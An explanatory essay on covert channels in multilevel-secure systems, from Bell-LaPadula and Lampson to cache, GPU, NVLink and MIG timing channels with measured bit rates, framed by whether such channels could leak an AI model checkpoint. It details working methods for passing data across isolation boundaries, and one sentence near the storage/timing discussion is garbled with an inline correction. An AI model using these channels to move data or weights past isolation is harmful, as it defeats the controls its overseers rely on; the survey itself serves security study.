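# Covert channels and bandwidth limits in systems that enforce security labels

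## Security labels and the leaks they do not stop

A covert channel is a path by which a program that handles secret data can pass information to another program even though the computer's access rules forbid the transfer. The sender changes something both programs can detect, such as how full a disk is or how quickly the processor responds, and the receiver treats the change as a signal, so the data never has to pass through a file the receiver may open. Computer scientists have studied covert channels since the early 1970s, mainly for military systems that keep files of several classifications on one machine. Many channels proved impractical to remove, so much of the work went into measuring their rates in bits per second and deciding what rate was acceptable. The same question now arises for large AI models. A checkpoint, the stored copy of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training),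 is vastly bigger than a document or an encryption key, so a channel that leaks a key in minutes may be too slow to matter for a checkpoint.

### Labels and the two Bell-LaPadula rules

Suppose a machine holds a file of war plans and runs two programs, H and L. Program H may read the plans because its user has a secret clearance, but program L may not because its user lacks one. The system enforces this rule using security labels, which are marks on the file and both programs that determine where information may flow. A label in the US military scheme combines a rank (unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret) with a set of categories for material that only some cleared people need. One label dominates another if its rank is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. Two labels are enough for most purposes, and the literature calls the more secret one "high" and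 the other "low".

The Department of Defense (1985) wrote these ideas into its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book. The Orange Book distinguishes two kinds of access control. Under discretionary access control, a user with permission to read a file can pass that permission on to someone else. Under mandatory access control, the system compares labels with clearances, and neither users nor their programs can change the outcome. The trusted computing base, or TCB, is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the label rules to hold.

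The best-known mandatory rules come from D. Elliott Bell and Leonard La Padula, who developed them at the MITRE Corporation in the early 1970s. The first rule, "no reading up", lets a program read a file only if the program's level dominates the file's. It carries over the practice for paper documents, where a person needs a secret clearance to open a secret folder. The second rule, "no writing down", lets a program write to a file only if the file's level dominates the program's. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restated both in modern notation, and for an ordinary program they come to one line:

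level of any file it reads ≤ level of the program ≤ level of any file it writes

A program may therefore write only to objects labeled at least as high as everything it reads from, so data may move to a higher label but not to a lower one.

The second rule has no close counterpart in the handling of paper documents. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) sets out the reasoning for it. A program that can read a high file and write a low one at the same time might copy from the first to the second. The low file's label would then no longer match its contents, and the system could no longer control that information. The system must therefore refuse the combination of accesses, even if nobody has caught the program copying or established that it intends to.

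That is why the rules are meant to hold even against a Trojan horse, a program that does something useful while also running hidden functions that abuse its user's authority. Suppose the user of program L has planted one in program H. The hidden code can read the war plans because H's user may read them. If the code tries to copy them into an unclassified file, the TCB blocks it. The code can copy them into a secret file, but L cannot read that file, and the code cannot relabel the copy because only the TCB controls labels. Nobody has to inspect H, which is a large practical advantage on a machine that runs thousands of programs by unknown authors. Bell did exempt trusted programs from the second rule, provided that someone first demonstrates that they will not mix information of different levels.

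However, the rules govern only the reading and writing of objects, meaning files and other containers that the model lists, and Rushby points out that Bell and La Padula never formally defined what it means to observe or alter an object. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls finding this gap at a MITRE meeting about an experimental secure kernel, the core of an operating system. Millen had just proved mathematically that the kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model. The kernel's designer then explained that a high program could use up the disk quota and a low program could detect this, so information could move from high to low without any program reading up or writing down. The proof was correct but did not cover the disk quota. Later theorists responded with a stricter property, noninterference, under which nothing a high program does changes what a low program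 observes.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The idea of a covert channel came from a commercial worry, not from military labels. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who wants to run someone else's service program and must give it some confidential data. If the program does its job badly, the customer can at least use the wrong outputs as evidence for a complaint, but if it passes the data to its owner, the customer will usually see no sign of the leak. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

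The note lists several ways a service can leak data to its owner. The service can keep the data until its owner next calls it, write them to a file in the owner's directory, or send the owner a message. It can encode them in the bill, which the owner has to see. It can signal through the locks that stop two programs from using one file at once. It can also vary how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes, which changes the machine's speed in a way another program can detect. Lampson conceded that this last channel is noisy and perhaps very slow, but argued that a suitable code would transmit the information reliably as long as there was any effect on performance.

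A confined program that never calls any other program cannot leak, but it also cannot do much, since even ordinary input and output go through the supervisor (the operating system). Lampson's alternative was to trust the supervisor to block every channel, which first requires a list of every channel. He doubted that any rigorous method would produce such a list for a system of even moderate complexity. For the subtlest channels, the supervisor would have to make the program's visible behaviour match what the customer had specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. Lampson expected this to take substantial resources. For customers who could accept some leakage, he mentioned a less demanding option, limiting the channel's capacity, and most of the later argument about bandwidth limits grows out of that suggestion.

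### What counts as a covert channel

Lampson used "covert" only for channels that nobody intended to carry information, such as a program's effect on system load. He put misuse of stored data in a separate class. The Department of Defense's Orange Book defines a covert channel more broadly, as any communication channel that allows a process (a running program) to "transfer information in a manner that violates the system's security policy". The current US government definition, in the glossary of the standards agency NIST, adds that two entities cooperate and that the transfer does not exceed their access authorizations. For example, H is allowed to fill the disk and L is allowed to check how much space is left, and only the combination breaks the policy.

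Whether a hidden signal is a covert channel depends on the security policy. Gligor (1993) compares two policies in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, the National Computer Security Center's handbook for the Orange Book's requirements. If the policy forbids all contact between H and L, a hidden signal in either direction is a covert channel. If the policy follows the Bell-LaPadula rules, L may write to H openly, so only hidden signals from H to L are covert channels.

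The concept of a covert channel is useful only when mandatory control blocks easier ways to leak data. Under purely discretionary control, H's user may share the war plans at will, and so may a Trojan horse running with that user's authority. It can copy the plans into a file that L's user can open, using ordinary requests that the operating system has no grounds to refuse. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* describes early timesharing machines that could usually protect one user's program from another's but could not prevent a user with a lower clearance from tricking a top secret user into releasing data through a Trojan horse. Gligor concludes that it makes no sense to ask how a program might leak data illicitly when nothing prevents it from releasing the data legitimately. Proctor and Neumann (1992) add in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* that a malicious user who already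 has a high clearance does not need a covert channel, because reading the file is easier. Gligor leaves out channels that only administrators could exploit, for much the same reason.

The literature sorts them into two types. In a storage channel, the sender changes some stored system state and the receiver detects the change. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes for the receiver. Millen's disk quota is a storage channel, and Lampson's machine that speeds up and slows down is a timing channel. The split is less firm than it looks. Gligor writes that "theoretically no fundamental distinction exists" between the two, and keeps the terms only for consistency with the Orange Book. Both types need a sender to alter something and a receiver to know when to look. If the receiver looks when a clock tells it to, the guide calls the channel a timing channel; if a stored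 flag replaces the clock, the same channel becomes a storage channel. The terms have lasted anyway. *Exploiting Page Faults for Covert Communication* (2025), for instance, which *Exploiting Page Faults for Covert Communication* (2025)

(Correction: the sentence just above, beginning "*Exploiting Page Faults*", is garbled and should be deleted; the text continues here.)

*Exploiting Page Faults for Covert Communication* (2025) still uses the same two categories, storage and timing. Its example of storage is changes to a file's size or permissions, and its example of timing is delays in reading memory.

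### Side channels and steganography

A covert channel has a sender that wants to communicate, while a side channel has a victim that reveals information without meaning to. Under NIST's *side channel* entry, an attacker infers a secret by observing incidental features of a running program, such as its execution time, memory use, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. Both kinds of channel can use the same physical mechanism. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities*, a 2025 paper, examines delays introduced by defences against RowHammer, a fault in which repeated access to one row of memory disturbs its neighbours. In its covert-channel setting, a sender and a receiver use the delays to exchange information. In its side-channel setting, an attacker with the same abilities observes a victim. Cooperation affects how fast information leaks, because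 a willing sender can choose a clear signal and repeat it, while a side-channel attacker must rely on whatever the victim happens to reveal.

NIST's *steganography* entry defines steganography as communication that hides its own existence. The two parties usually have permission to exchange messages, and they hide the forbidden data inside the permitted messages. Millen's standard example is a picture in which the two lowest-order bits of each pixel carry a secret message, a change too small for anyone to notice. Lampson's doctored bill is another example. Closing a covert channel between H and L would not stop H from hiding data in a picture it is allowed to send.

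### Bits per second and reference sizes

One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, if both answers are equally likely beforehand. This literature measures a channel's bandwidth in bits per second, which Gligor calls an abuse of terminology because engineers originally measured bandwidth in hertz. Capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information with arbitrarily few errors. Noise can push the useful rate far below the apparent one. Proctor and Neumann describe a channel that seems to carry one bit per second but is so noisy that only a millionth of a bit of usable information gets through per second. At that rate, a spy could still get one yes-or-no answer in almost twelve days.

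How serious a channel's rate is depends on the size of the secret. File sizes are usually given in bytes of eight bits each, so comparing a file with a channel measured in bits per second requires multiplying the file's size by eight. The table assumes a page of 3,000 characters at one byte each, and a checkpoint of one terabyte (a trillion bytes), enough for 500 billion weights at two bytes each.

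| Secret | Size in bits | Size in 512-bit keys |
|---|---:|---:|
| Encryption key | 512 | 1 |
| Page of text | 24,000 | about 47 |
| 1 TB checkpoint | 8,000,000,000,000 | about 15.6 billion |

Millen used the example of the 512-bit key to argue against the Orange Book, which treated channels below one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. At exactly one bit per second, the key leaks in under nine minutes and the page of text in under seven hours. The checkpoint is about the size of 333 million such pages.

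## How shared system state carries data between labels

Millen's disk quota is an example of a common pattern, in which the high program H changes something the TCB tracks, and the low program L then makes an ordinary request whose outcome depends on the change. Loepere's *Covert Channel Analysis* (1984), a bulletin for developers of the Multics time-sharing system, pointed out that each of these channels uses an unlabeled piece of information that one program can affect and another can sense. The TCB does not treat this information as data, so it cannot apply the label rules to it.

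### One channel step by step: the upgraded directory

An upgraded directory is a directory labeled high inside a directory labeled low. Only a low program (L) can create or remove one, because both operations change the low parent directory and a high program (H) may not write to anything low. So L creates the directory, H keeps files in it, and L has to remove it when nobody needs it any more.

Gligor uses this arrangement to show how a harmless-looking convention can leak information. The example follows the UNIX interface, in which a program cannot remove a directory that still has something in it. When L asks to remove the high directory, the TCB must check whether it is empty, and L learns the result from whether it receives an error message. L cannot list the directory or open any file in it, but H can send L information by controlling whether the directory is empty.

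| Bit | What H does | What happens when L tries to remove the directory | Before the next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Puts a file in the directory | The system returns an error | H deletes the file |
| 0 | Leaves the directory empty | The removal succeeds | L creates the directory again |

A round has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit. L gets the same error whether H stores one file or a thousand. As with the disk quota, neither program reads up or writes down. The forbidden transfer happens inside the TCB, which reads high state to answer a low request.

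H and L run independently, so they must agree on when one bit ends and the next begins. If L checks twice before H has prepared the next bit, it will record the same bit twice. A channel may therefore need two further signals, one from H to say that a bit is ready and one from L to say that it has read the bit. The label rules let L send its signal up to H openly, but H's signal goes in the forbidden direction and must be covert, like the data. Gligor notes that H can avoid a separate signal by mixing synchronisation marks into the data, much as network packets include formatting bits, but the marks use some of the bandwidth. The two programs can also synchronise using a shared clock.

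Multics did not have this channel because it let a program remove a directory along with everything beneath it, so the request succeeded whether or not H had stored anything there. UNIX could adopt the same rule, but existing programs may rely on the system's refusal to delete a directory that is still in use. Gligor concludes that the channel cannot be eliminated without changing an interface that users depend on.

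### Full disks, full tables and busy files

According to Loepere, by far the most common covert channels come from the ability to exhaust a resource that the whole system shares. His example is a disk pack, a removable set of disks, that programs at several levels may use. To send a 1, H takes the last free record on the pack, and to send a 0, it leaves that record free. L then asks for a record and sees whether it gets one.

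Any pool of fixed size can carry data this way. Gligor describes using the system's table of running programs. L fills the table by starting programs that do nothing, H either frees an entry or does not, and L then tries to start one more program, which succeeds only if H freed an entry. Applications can create the same problem even on an operating system that has dealt with its own tables. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Developer's Guide*, which covers a version of UNIX with security labels, warns about servers that accept requests from clients at several labels. If the request queue has a finite size, clients can signal to one another by filling it.

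Proctor and Neumann trace these channels to dynamic allocation, the practice of assigning resources to whichever level needs them at the moment. When H takes capacity that L could otherwise have had, L can detect the shortage. There would be no channel if the pool were too large for even the heaviest possible load to exhaust. But then the system could usually have given each level a fixed share from the start, and sharing would have saved nothing. The same sharing that saves resources also creates the leak, which helps explain why designers found these channels so hard to eliminate.

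Some resources can be used by only one program at a time. Loepere gives the example of a file that a program can open for exclusive use. H either opens the file or leaves it alone, and L finds out which by trying to open it. A printer works the same way if only one program can attach to it at a time. So does a file system that the computer cannot disconnect while any program is using part of it, because L can request the disconnection and see whether the answer is "busy".

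Locks can leak information even when the policy explicitly permits what H is doing. A high program may read a low file, but if L changes the file during the read, H may end up with a useless mixture of old and new contents. H therefore usually locks the file while reading it. L's attempts to write to the file then fail, which reveals that a higher-level program is reading it. Proctor and Neumann find a similar problem when L writes data up to a higher level. If the system reports that there was no room, it discloses how full the high storage is, but without any report L can never rely on the transfer. They argue that a practical system cannot offer reliable writing up without a covert channel.

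### Counters, identifiers and status values

L can sometimes receive data without running into a limit, by reading event counts. These are values that change whenever some event occurs. Many systems number things in order or keep statistics about them, and a program that can read these numbers can work out what other programs have been doing.

Loepere describes a channel based on the order in which a system hands out disk space. L requests a unit of space and asks which one it received. H then either requests a unit or does not. L requests another, and if its number is the next in sequence, H took nothing in between. The disk can be almost empty throughout, so this channel does not produce the suspicious run of "disk full" errors that the disk-pack channel does.

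An event count can carry more information per round than an error message with two outcomes, which carries at most one bit. If H takes from zero to seven units between L's two requests, and nothing else takes any, L can distinguish eight cases, which is three bits.

HiStar, a research operating system from Stanford and UCLA, lets programs create their own categories of secret data and gives each category an identifier. In *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*, Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues explain that the kernel generates these identifiers by encrypting a counter. The identifiers never repeat, but a program that receives two of them cannot tell how many others the kernel issued in between. HiStar also omits the UNIX record of when a file was last read. If a high process reads a low file and the system updates this record, a low process can see that the read took place. Zeldovich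 and colleagues consider accurate access times to be, in many situations, fundamentally at odds with controlling information flow.

### Noise and aggregation

A channel is noiseless if L decodes every bit correctly with probability 1, regardless of what other programs do. The upgraded directory meets this standard because H and L can use a private directory that no other program touches. The disk pack meets it only if no other program uses the pack during the transmission. If H takes the last record to send a 1 and an unrelated program then deletes a file, L gets a record and wrongly reads a 0. Loepere's example therefore specifies a pack that other programs are unlikely to use.

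H and L can compensate for noise with error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits so that L can repair mistakes, or L can detect an error and ask H to resend the bit. Both methods make the channel reliable but slower. Proctor and Neumann give the example of a channel that delivers one reading every 1,000 seconds, with each reading right only 75 percent of the time. A spy who wants the answer to one yes-or-no question gets a first reading in about 17 minutes but needs around five hours to be 99 percent sure, which is about how long it would take to collect 19 readings and go with the majority. Noise of this kind therefore delays the spy, and the value of that delay depends on how long the answer stays sensitive.

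Aggregation increases a covert channel's bandwidth. H and L may spend much of each round synchronising, so they can save time by sending several bits each time they synchronise. In serial aggregation, H sets ten upgraded directories before handing over to L, which then tests all ten. Suppose, for illustration, that a handover takes 90 milliseconds and each directory takes 10. One directory per handover gives 10 bits per second, while ten directories give about 53.

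In parallel aggregation, several pairs of senders and receivers work at the same time. Gligor notes that this reaches full speed only if the system runs all the pairs together on separate processors; otherwise they take turns and the rate falls to that of a serial channel. The senders also have to coordinate, but they can exchange messages freely because they are all high, and the receivers can do the same at their own level. An analyst who measures each channel separately can therefore underestimate how much a machine leaks, and a limit on each channel does not by itself limit the total.

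### Labels that change while programs run

Unlike the fixed labels discussed so far, labels in several research systems from the 2000s could change at run time, so a program could start with no restrictions and pick them up as it handled private data. In these systems, a label is a set of tags, each standing for a category such as "Bob's private data". A program may send a message to another only if the receiver's label has, or can acquire, all of the sender's tags.

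The systems differ in how the receiver acquires them. In one of them, Asbestos, the kernel adds the tags automatically when it delivers the message. This looks safe, since anyone who hears a secret gets marked as having heard it. Krohn and Tromer, in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, show how it leaks. (DIFC stands for decentralized information flow control, in which ordinary programs can create tags of their own.)

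Suppose H carries the tag t and has to pass the bits "01" to L, which has no tags and has to stay that way. L starts two helper programs, also without tags, and provisionally records "00". H sends a message to a helper if the corresponding bit is 0 and does nothing if it is 1. The first helper therefore receives a message, acquires the tag t, and can no longer write to L without passing the tag on. The second helper receives no message, so its label stays empty and it may still write to L. After an agreed wait, it tells L to change the second bit to 1, which leaves L with "01" and no tags.

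The kernel tracked every message correctly but missed the transfer because the first helper conveyed part of the information by not sending a message. With n helpers, H can send n bits in each waiting period, and starting new helpers in Asbestos takes very few resources. Krohn and Tromer put the resulting rate at kilobits per second, at least a thousand times the Orange Book's one bit per second.

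The designers of Asbestos knew that changing labels could carry information, and regarded the problem as inherent in any system that checks such labels at run time. The designs of HiStar and Flume, an extension to Linux, suggest that this view was too pessimistic. In both systems, a program's label changes only when the program itself requests it, so each helper must choose whether to add the tag t before any message arrives. A helper that adds t can receive messages from H but cannot write to L, while one that does not add it can write to L but never receives messages from H. In either case, H cannot affect what the helper sends to L.

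The designers also had to close channels other than automatic labeling. Flume keeps a set of privileges available to every program. A program that could count the set would notice when another program added to it, so Flume does not let any program list its contents. Flume also gives senders no indication of whether a label check blocked their messages. In HiStar, a thread (a running sequence of instructions) can read another thread's label only if it could already read data at that level.

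HiStar has something similar to the upgraded directory. A program allowed to change a high container, HiStar's counterpart to a directory, can delete a low container inside it, and low programs can detect the deletion. Zeldovich and colleagues accept this as a small leak authorised in advance, because only a program with the authority to release the data can set up such an arrangement.

Krohn and Tromer proved that a mathematical model of Flume's interface satisfies noninterference with high probability. They concede that nothing guarantees that Flume's 30,000 lines of code match the model, and that the model leaves out the processor, cache, memory, disk and network. The proof is still useful because it shows that the interface itself does not create a channel like the one in Asbestos, so a careful implementer at least has a chance of avoiding one. HiStar's designers also acknowledged that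 a program can vary its use of the processor in a way that other programs notice, and that they did not know how to solve covert timing channels.

### Shared state on an ordinary Linux machine

Standard Linux has no such discipline, and programs on it share a great deal of system state. Zeldovich and colleagues illustrate this with a virus scanner that can read a user's private files and an update program that can reach the internet. If an attacker controls both, the scanner can signal to the update program by locking different parts of the virus database, claiming particular network port numbers, varying how much memory or disk it uses, or changing its title in the list of running programs. It can also pass the data through a legitimate third program that normally relays information. Zeldovich and colleagues give no rates for these channels and describe them as less efficient than sending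 the data over a network connection or leaving it in a temporary file.

Containers, now a common way to separate applications on Linux, hide some of this shared state. A container gives a group of programs its own view of the file system, the running programs and the network ports, so port numbers and program titles are normally not visible from outside. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the same memory and often the same disk. Unless an administrator divides up the memory and disk, a program in one container can detect when another container has used a lot of either.

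### Which channels a different interface would remove

Gligor considers it unresolved whether a covert channel differs from an ordinary design flaw, but offers a practical test. Gligor calls a channel "fundamental" if it would appear in any operating system under any interpretation of the security model. A channel that appears only because of how a given system interprets the model is specific to that system. If no evidence justifies the interpretation, Gligor calls the channel "unjustifiable" and says the developers should remove it.

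The upgraded directory channel is specific to systems that follow the UNIX convention, as Multics shows. The leak through Asbestos labels is likewise specific to automatic relabeling, since Flume offers similar protection without automatic relabeling. Channels through a shared pool of memory segments are also specific to a design choice, because a system could give each level a separate pool, though Gligor warns that this may reduce performance and is not always possible.

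The test helps sort channels by whether someone could remove them, but it indicates little about how disruptive removal would be. Numbering disk units unpredictably would inconvenience hardly anyone. Changing how UNIX removes directories could break existing programs, and dividing every disk and table by level would defeat much of the purpose of having one machine. I expect the channels that are disruptive to remove will remain in most systems, whatever their category.

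Fundamental channels come from sharing hardware. As long as H and L take turns on one processor, or reach memory over the same connection, each can slow the other down, and Gligor notes that rewriting the TCB's specification does not prevent this. Giving each processor its own cache does not remove the channel, because the two programs can fill their caches and compete for the memory connection again.

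## How timing on shared hardware carries data between labels

The label rules control which files a low-labeled process L may open but not how long L has to wait. When L shares a processor, a memory connection or a cache with a high-labeled process H, H's work can delay L's. L can detect the delay by timing its own work, without opening anything labeled high.

### Taking turns on one processor

An operating system shares one processor among many programs by running them in turn. Each turn lasts at most a fixed time, the quantum, which Gligor puts at 50 to 1,000 milliseconds on typical systems of the early 1990s. If a program stops early, for instance to wait for data from disk, the next program starts sooner.

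In 1978, Huskamp described two covert channels that follow from this arrangement. In the "quantum-time" channel, H and L agree beforehand on a short running time that stands for 0 and a longer one that stands for 1. In each of its turns, H runs for one of these times and then stops. L works out which bit H sent by measuring how long it waited for the processor. If H gets a turn every 200 milliseconds and sends one bit in each, the channel carries five bits per second. If L can distinguish four running times instead of two, each turn carries two bits and the rate doubles.

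In the "interquantum-time" channel, H runs at each agreed moment to send a 1 and stays idle to send a 0. Two programs cannot run on one processor at the same moment, so L learns which bit was sent by trying to run at that moment too.

When only H and L are running on the machine, L can decode every bit of the quantum-time channel correctly, at least for some quantum lengths. A third program adds noise because L cannot tell which program it was waiting for. Both channels are fundamental in Gligor's sense.

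### Waiting for memory, disks and caches

On a machine with several processors, H and L can run at the same time, but they compete for whatever the processors share. The usual example is the bus, the wiring that links processors to memory. Each instruction that refers to memory occupies part of this path for at least one memory cycle. H sends a 1 by using memory heavily and a 0 by not using it, and L times a standard batch of its own memory accesses to read the bit. If each processor has its own bus, H and L compete for the memory's ports instead.

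Disks can also carry data through timing, because L's request takes longer when H's requests are ahead of it in the queue. Gligor's guide lists timing channels through I/O scheduling and through controllers that several devices share.

A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. H can fill part of the cache with its own data, which pushes L's data out. L discovers this later, when its data take longer to arrive, so H does not have to be active during the measurement, as it does with a bus. The cache therefore stores state, as in a storage channel, but L needs a clock to read it.

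Private caches fail as a remedy partly because they leave the competition for memory in place. Maurice, Weber and colleagues (2017) explain another reason in *Hello from the Other Side*. In the Intel processors they studied, all the cores share a large last-level cache, which keeps a copy of everything in the private caches. When the shared cache drops an item, the private caches must drop it too, so H can remove data from L's private cache while running on a different core.

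Graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the computing for large AI models, have the same weakness in a different part of the hardware. In *Network-on-Chip Microarchitecture-based Covert Channel in GPUs*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2021) studied a GPU whose cores each have a private cache. Neighbouring cores still share a connection to the rest of the chip, and when two of them wrote to memory at full speed, each took about twice as long as it did alone.

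### What can serve as a clock

Every timing channel needs a clock, because the receiving program can identify a long delay only by comparing it with something regular. The receiver uses the clock to measure how long an operation took, and the sender and receiver both use it to agree on when one bit ends and the next begins.

To measure time, a program can usually read a processor counter that advances with every clock cycle, but anything that proceeds at a steady pace will do. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) measured one delay by counting how many memory accesses a program could complete before an expected event. The normal count was 20 to 30, and a higher count meant that something had delayed the event. L could therefore still measure time by counting its own steps, even if the system hid every official clock.

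Keeping the sender, H, and the receiver, L, synchronised can be difficult. Maurice and colleagues point out that two virtual machines in a cloud have no synchronised clock. If the system suspends L, L misses some bits, and if it suspends H, L reads bits that H never sent. Neither program has a simple way to tell that the other has stopped. One solution is to include regular changes in the signal that mark where each bit begins, as some computer networks do.

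GPUs make synchronisation much easier. On the chip that Ahn and colleagues tested, every core has its own clock register, and the registers of two neighbouring cores differed by fewer than five cycles on average. That difference is small compared with the 200 to 250 cycles needed for a single access to the cache that all the cores share, so the two programs could stay synchronised without exchanging signals. Designers have tried to counter timing channels by denying programs precise clocks, most famously through "fuzzy time".

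### From cache theory to working cloud channels

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a hypervisor is the program that divides the real hardware among several of them. Around 1990, engineers on the VAX security kernel, an early hypervisor built for security, worked hard to limit timing channels between its virtual machines. Hu described the first cache channel in 1992, but only in theory. *Whispers in the Hyper-space* (Wu, Xu and Wang, 2012) suggests that research in the field then slowed because the VAX project ended and few other systems used virtual machines.

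In 2005, Percival built the first working cache channel, with H and L running simultaneously on one core, and estimated that it could carry 400 kilobytes (3.2 million bits) per second with error correction. When Ristenpart and colleagues tried a cache channel between virtual machines on Amazon's EC2 cloud in 2009, they got 0.2 bits per second, a fifth of the acceptable rate given in the Orange Book. Many people concluded that covert channels in the cloud were nearly harmless.

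Wu and colleagues traced the drop to three causes:

- Percival's method divided the cache into 32 regions and sent data through each. A program in a virtual machine does not know which physical memory it is using, and the cloud versions could distinguish only two regions.
- The method needed H and L to take strict turns, but the hypervisor often ran other virtual machines in between. Xu and colleagues had found in 2011 that only 10.5 percent of L's readings on EC2 were usable.
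- The hypervisor moved virtual machines from core to core, so H and L often had no cache in common.

The hardware could still carry a faster signal despite these obstacles. Wu and colleagues stopped using cache regions and had L observe only whether memory was fast or slow during an agreed interval. They also moved the channel from the cache to the path between processors and memory, which every core uses. A few rare memory operations briefly block all other memory access, so H can use them to slow L down even from a different processor. The newest machine they tested had no shared bus, but its processors imitated the old behaviour for these operations, so the channel still worked.

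In a quiet test, the raw signal carried about 38,000 bits per second, but reliable transmission was far slower. Between two virtual machines on a laboratory server, Wu and colleagues measured 747 bits per second with 0.09 percent errors. On EC2 they got 344 bits per second with 0.39 percent errors, until the hypervisor began to throttle the two virtual machines for using too much processor time. Wu's team then slowed the signal and added redundancy, which brought the rate to 108 bits per second with 0.75 percent errors.

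Five years later, Maurice and colleagues returned to the cache and reached 45.25 kilobytes (362,000 bits) per second on EC2, with no errors after correction. Their main contribution was a better way to handle suspended programs. They numbered the pieces of each message so that L could request missing ones, and used a code that exposed spurious bits. The channel was reliable enough to carry an ordinary remote login session between two virtual machines, which even a very small error rate would have broken. They also list a cache channel that reached nearly 4 million bits per second outside a virtual machine, but it needed H and L to share memory, which EC2 does not permit.

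### Channels inside a GPU

A GPU has many cores that do similar work at the same time, so it suits the parallel aggregation described earlier. Naghibijouybari, Khasawneh and Abu-Ghazaleh (2017), in *Constructing and Characterizing Covert Channels on GPGPUs*, tested three generations of NVIDIA chips. Their simplest channels, through caches and arithmetic units, carried roughly 20,000 to 40,000 bits per second. Restarting both programs for every bit took much of the time. Keeping the programs running and synchronising them through the cache raised the rate to 75,000 bits per second on the two newer chips. Using six parts of the cache at once raised it to 285,000, and doing the same on all 15 cores of one chip raised it to over 4 million, still without errors.

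Ahn and colleagues used a V100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU with 80 cores. One pair of neighbouring cores carried about a million bits per second, and all 40 pairs together carried about 24 million with negligible error. The total is less than 40 times the single rate because H had to create more contention per bit to keep errors down. When H and L could not run on neighbouring cores and had to use the wider clusters that contain the pairs, the total fell to just under 4 million, with an error rate of about 3 percent.

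Neither experiment had much isolation to defeat, because both teams ran H and L as two streams of work within a single process. Ahn and colleagues did confirm that separate processes gave the same high rate. These results therefore show how much data the hardware can carry between programs running side by side on it, but they do not test a boundary meant to keep tenants apart.

GPUs can also share hardware with ordinary processors. *Leaky Buddies* (2020) reports covert channels on chips that contain both, with rates of about 70,000 bits per second through the shared cache and 392,400 through contention, at the setting with the fewest errors.

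### Servers with several GPUs

The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so the machines that hold their weights have several, joined by fast connections such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Giving H and L separate GPUs removes the channels within a chip but not those over the connections between chips.

*Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) describes a channel in which a program running on one GPU affects the cache of another. The best rate was 3.95 MB/s, with 1.3 percent errors. If "MB" means megabytes, that is about 32 million bits per second, faster than any of the channels within a chip. But the paper gives the length of its test message as "1Mb", so "MB" may mean megabits, which would make the rate about 4 million bits per second.

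Later experiments used congestion on NVLink and were much slower. In *Beyond the Bridge* (2024), a transfer between two V100s took about 28,000 clock cycles when the link was idle and 68,000 when H was using it. The resulting channel carried 45,500 bits per second with 3.22 percent errors. *NVBleed* (2025) reports 60,710 bits per second with 1.86 percent errors on a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight GPUs, and 70,590 with 4.78 percent errors on Google's cloud. In both cases H and L ran inside the same virtual machine. A second design read NVLink's own counters, much as the channels in the previous section read event counts, but carried only 1,390 bits per second on the DGX-1, with more errors.

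*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, a 2024 survey, calls GPU interconnects an "emerging and under-protected attack surface", particularly in AI data centres. The measured rates give some reason for concern, but *NVBleed*'s covert-channel rates apply only within one virtual machine. *NVBleed* also reports leakage between separate virtual machines on Google's cloud and demonstrates a side-channel attack there.

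### GPUs divided into partitions

To keep different customers' programs separate, NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a chip into partitions, each with its own cores, caches and memory. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024), which has an NVIDIA co-author, notes that all partitions still share the last-level TLB, a cache of translations from a program's memory addresses to physical ones. The survey on confidential computing lists a covert channel through this cache.

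Nazaraliyev and colleagues found two more channels on the GH200, an NVIDIA module that closely links a 72-core processor with a GPU. To save time, the GH200 moves blocks of memory that the GPU uses often from the processor's memory into the GPU's. The hardware counts accesses to a block and normally moves it after 256. It has only 256 counters, which the partitions share. To send a 1, H uses enough memory of its own to take over the counter tracking L's block, which restarts L's count. L then detects that its block has not moved when expected and records a 1.

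The channel carried 8,500 bits per second with 1.5 percent errors when H and L were in separate MIG partitions and separate containers, the strongest isolation NVIDIA offers on this hardware. Using two groups of counters at once raised the rate to 15,500 bits per second, with about 5 percent errors. The second channel used the driver, the software that manages the GPU for all partitions. H kept the driver busy, so L's block moved late. This channel carried 8,100 bits per second with 4 percent errors, but it worked in only about half of the runs because H could not control the delays well.

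NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue, because the leakage is coarse-grained and untrusted customers do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack does not need a shared NVLink. NVIDIA's argument about coarse leakage is also weaker for covert channels than for side channels. A coarse signal limits what an attacker can infer from a victim's normal activity, but a cooperating sender can use it to send any file one bit at a time.

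### The measured rates

All rates in the table are converted to bits per second. Maurice and colleagues list the earliest results, and a dash means that they give no error rate.

| Experiment | Shared hardware | Separation between H and L | Bits per second | Errors |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Percival, 2005 | Cache of one core | Separate programs | 3,200,000 (estimate) | – |
| Ristenpart, 2009 | Cache, Amazon EC2 | Virtual machines | 0.2 | – |
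| Xu, 2011, quiet | Cache, test system | Virtual machines | 215 | 5.12% |
| Xu, 2011, third virtual machine added | Cache, test system | Virtual machines | 81 | 28% |
| Wu and colleagues, laboratory | Path to memory, Intel server | Virtual machines | 747 | 0.09% |
| Wu and colleagues, cloud | Path to memory, Amazon EC2 | Virtual machines | 344 | 0.39% |
| Wu and colleagues, cloud, throttled | Path to memory, Amazon EC2 | Virtual machines | 108 | 0.75% |
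| Maurice and colleagues, quiet | Last-level cache, Amazon EC2 | Virtual machines | 362,000 | 0% |
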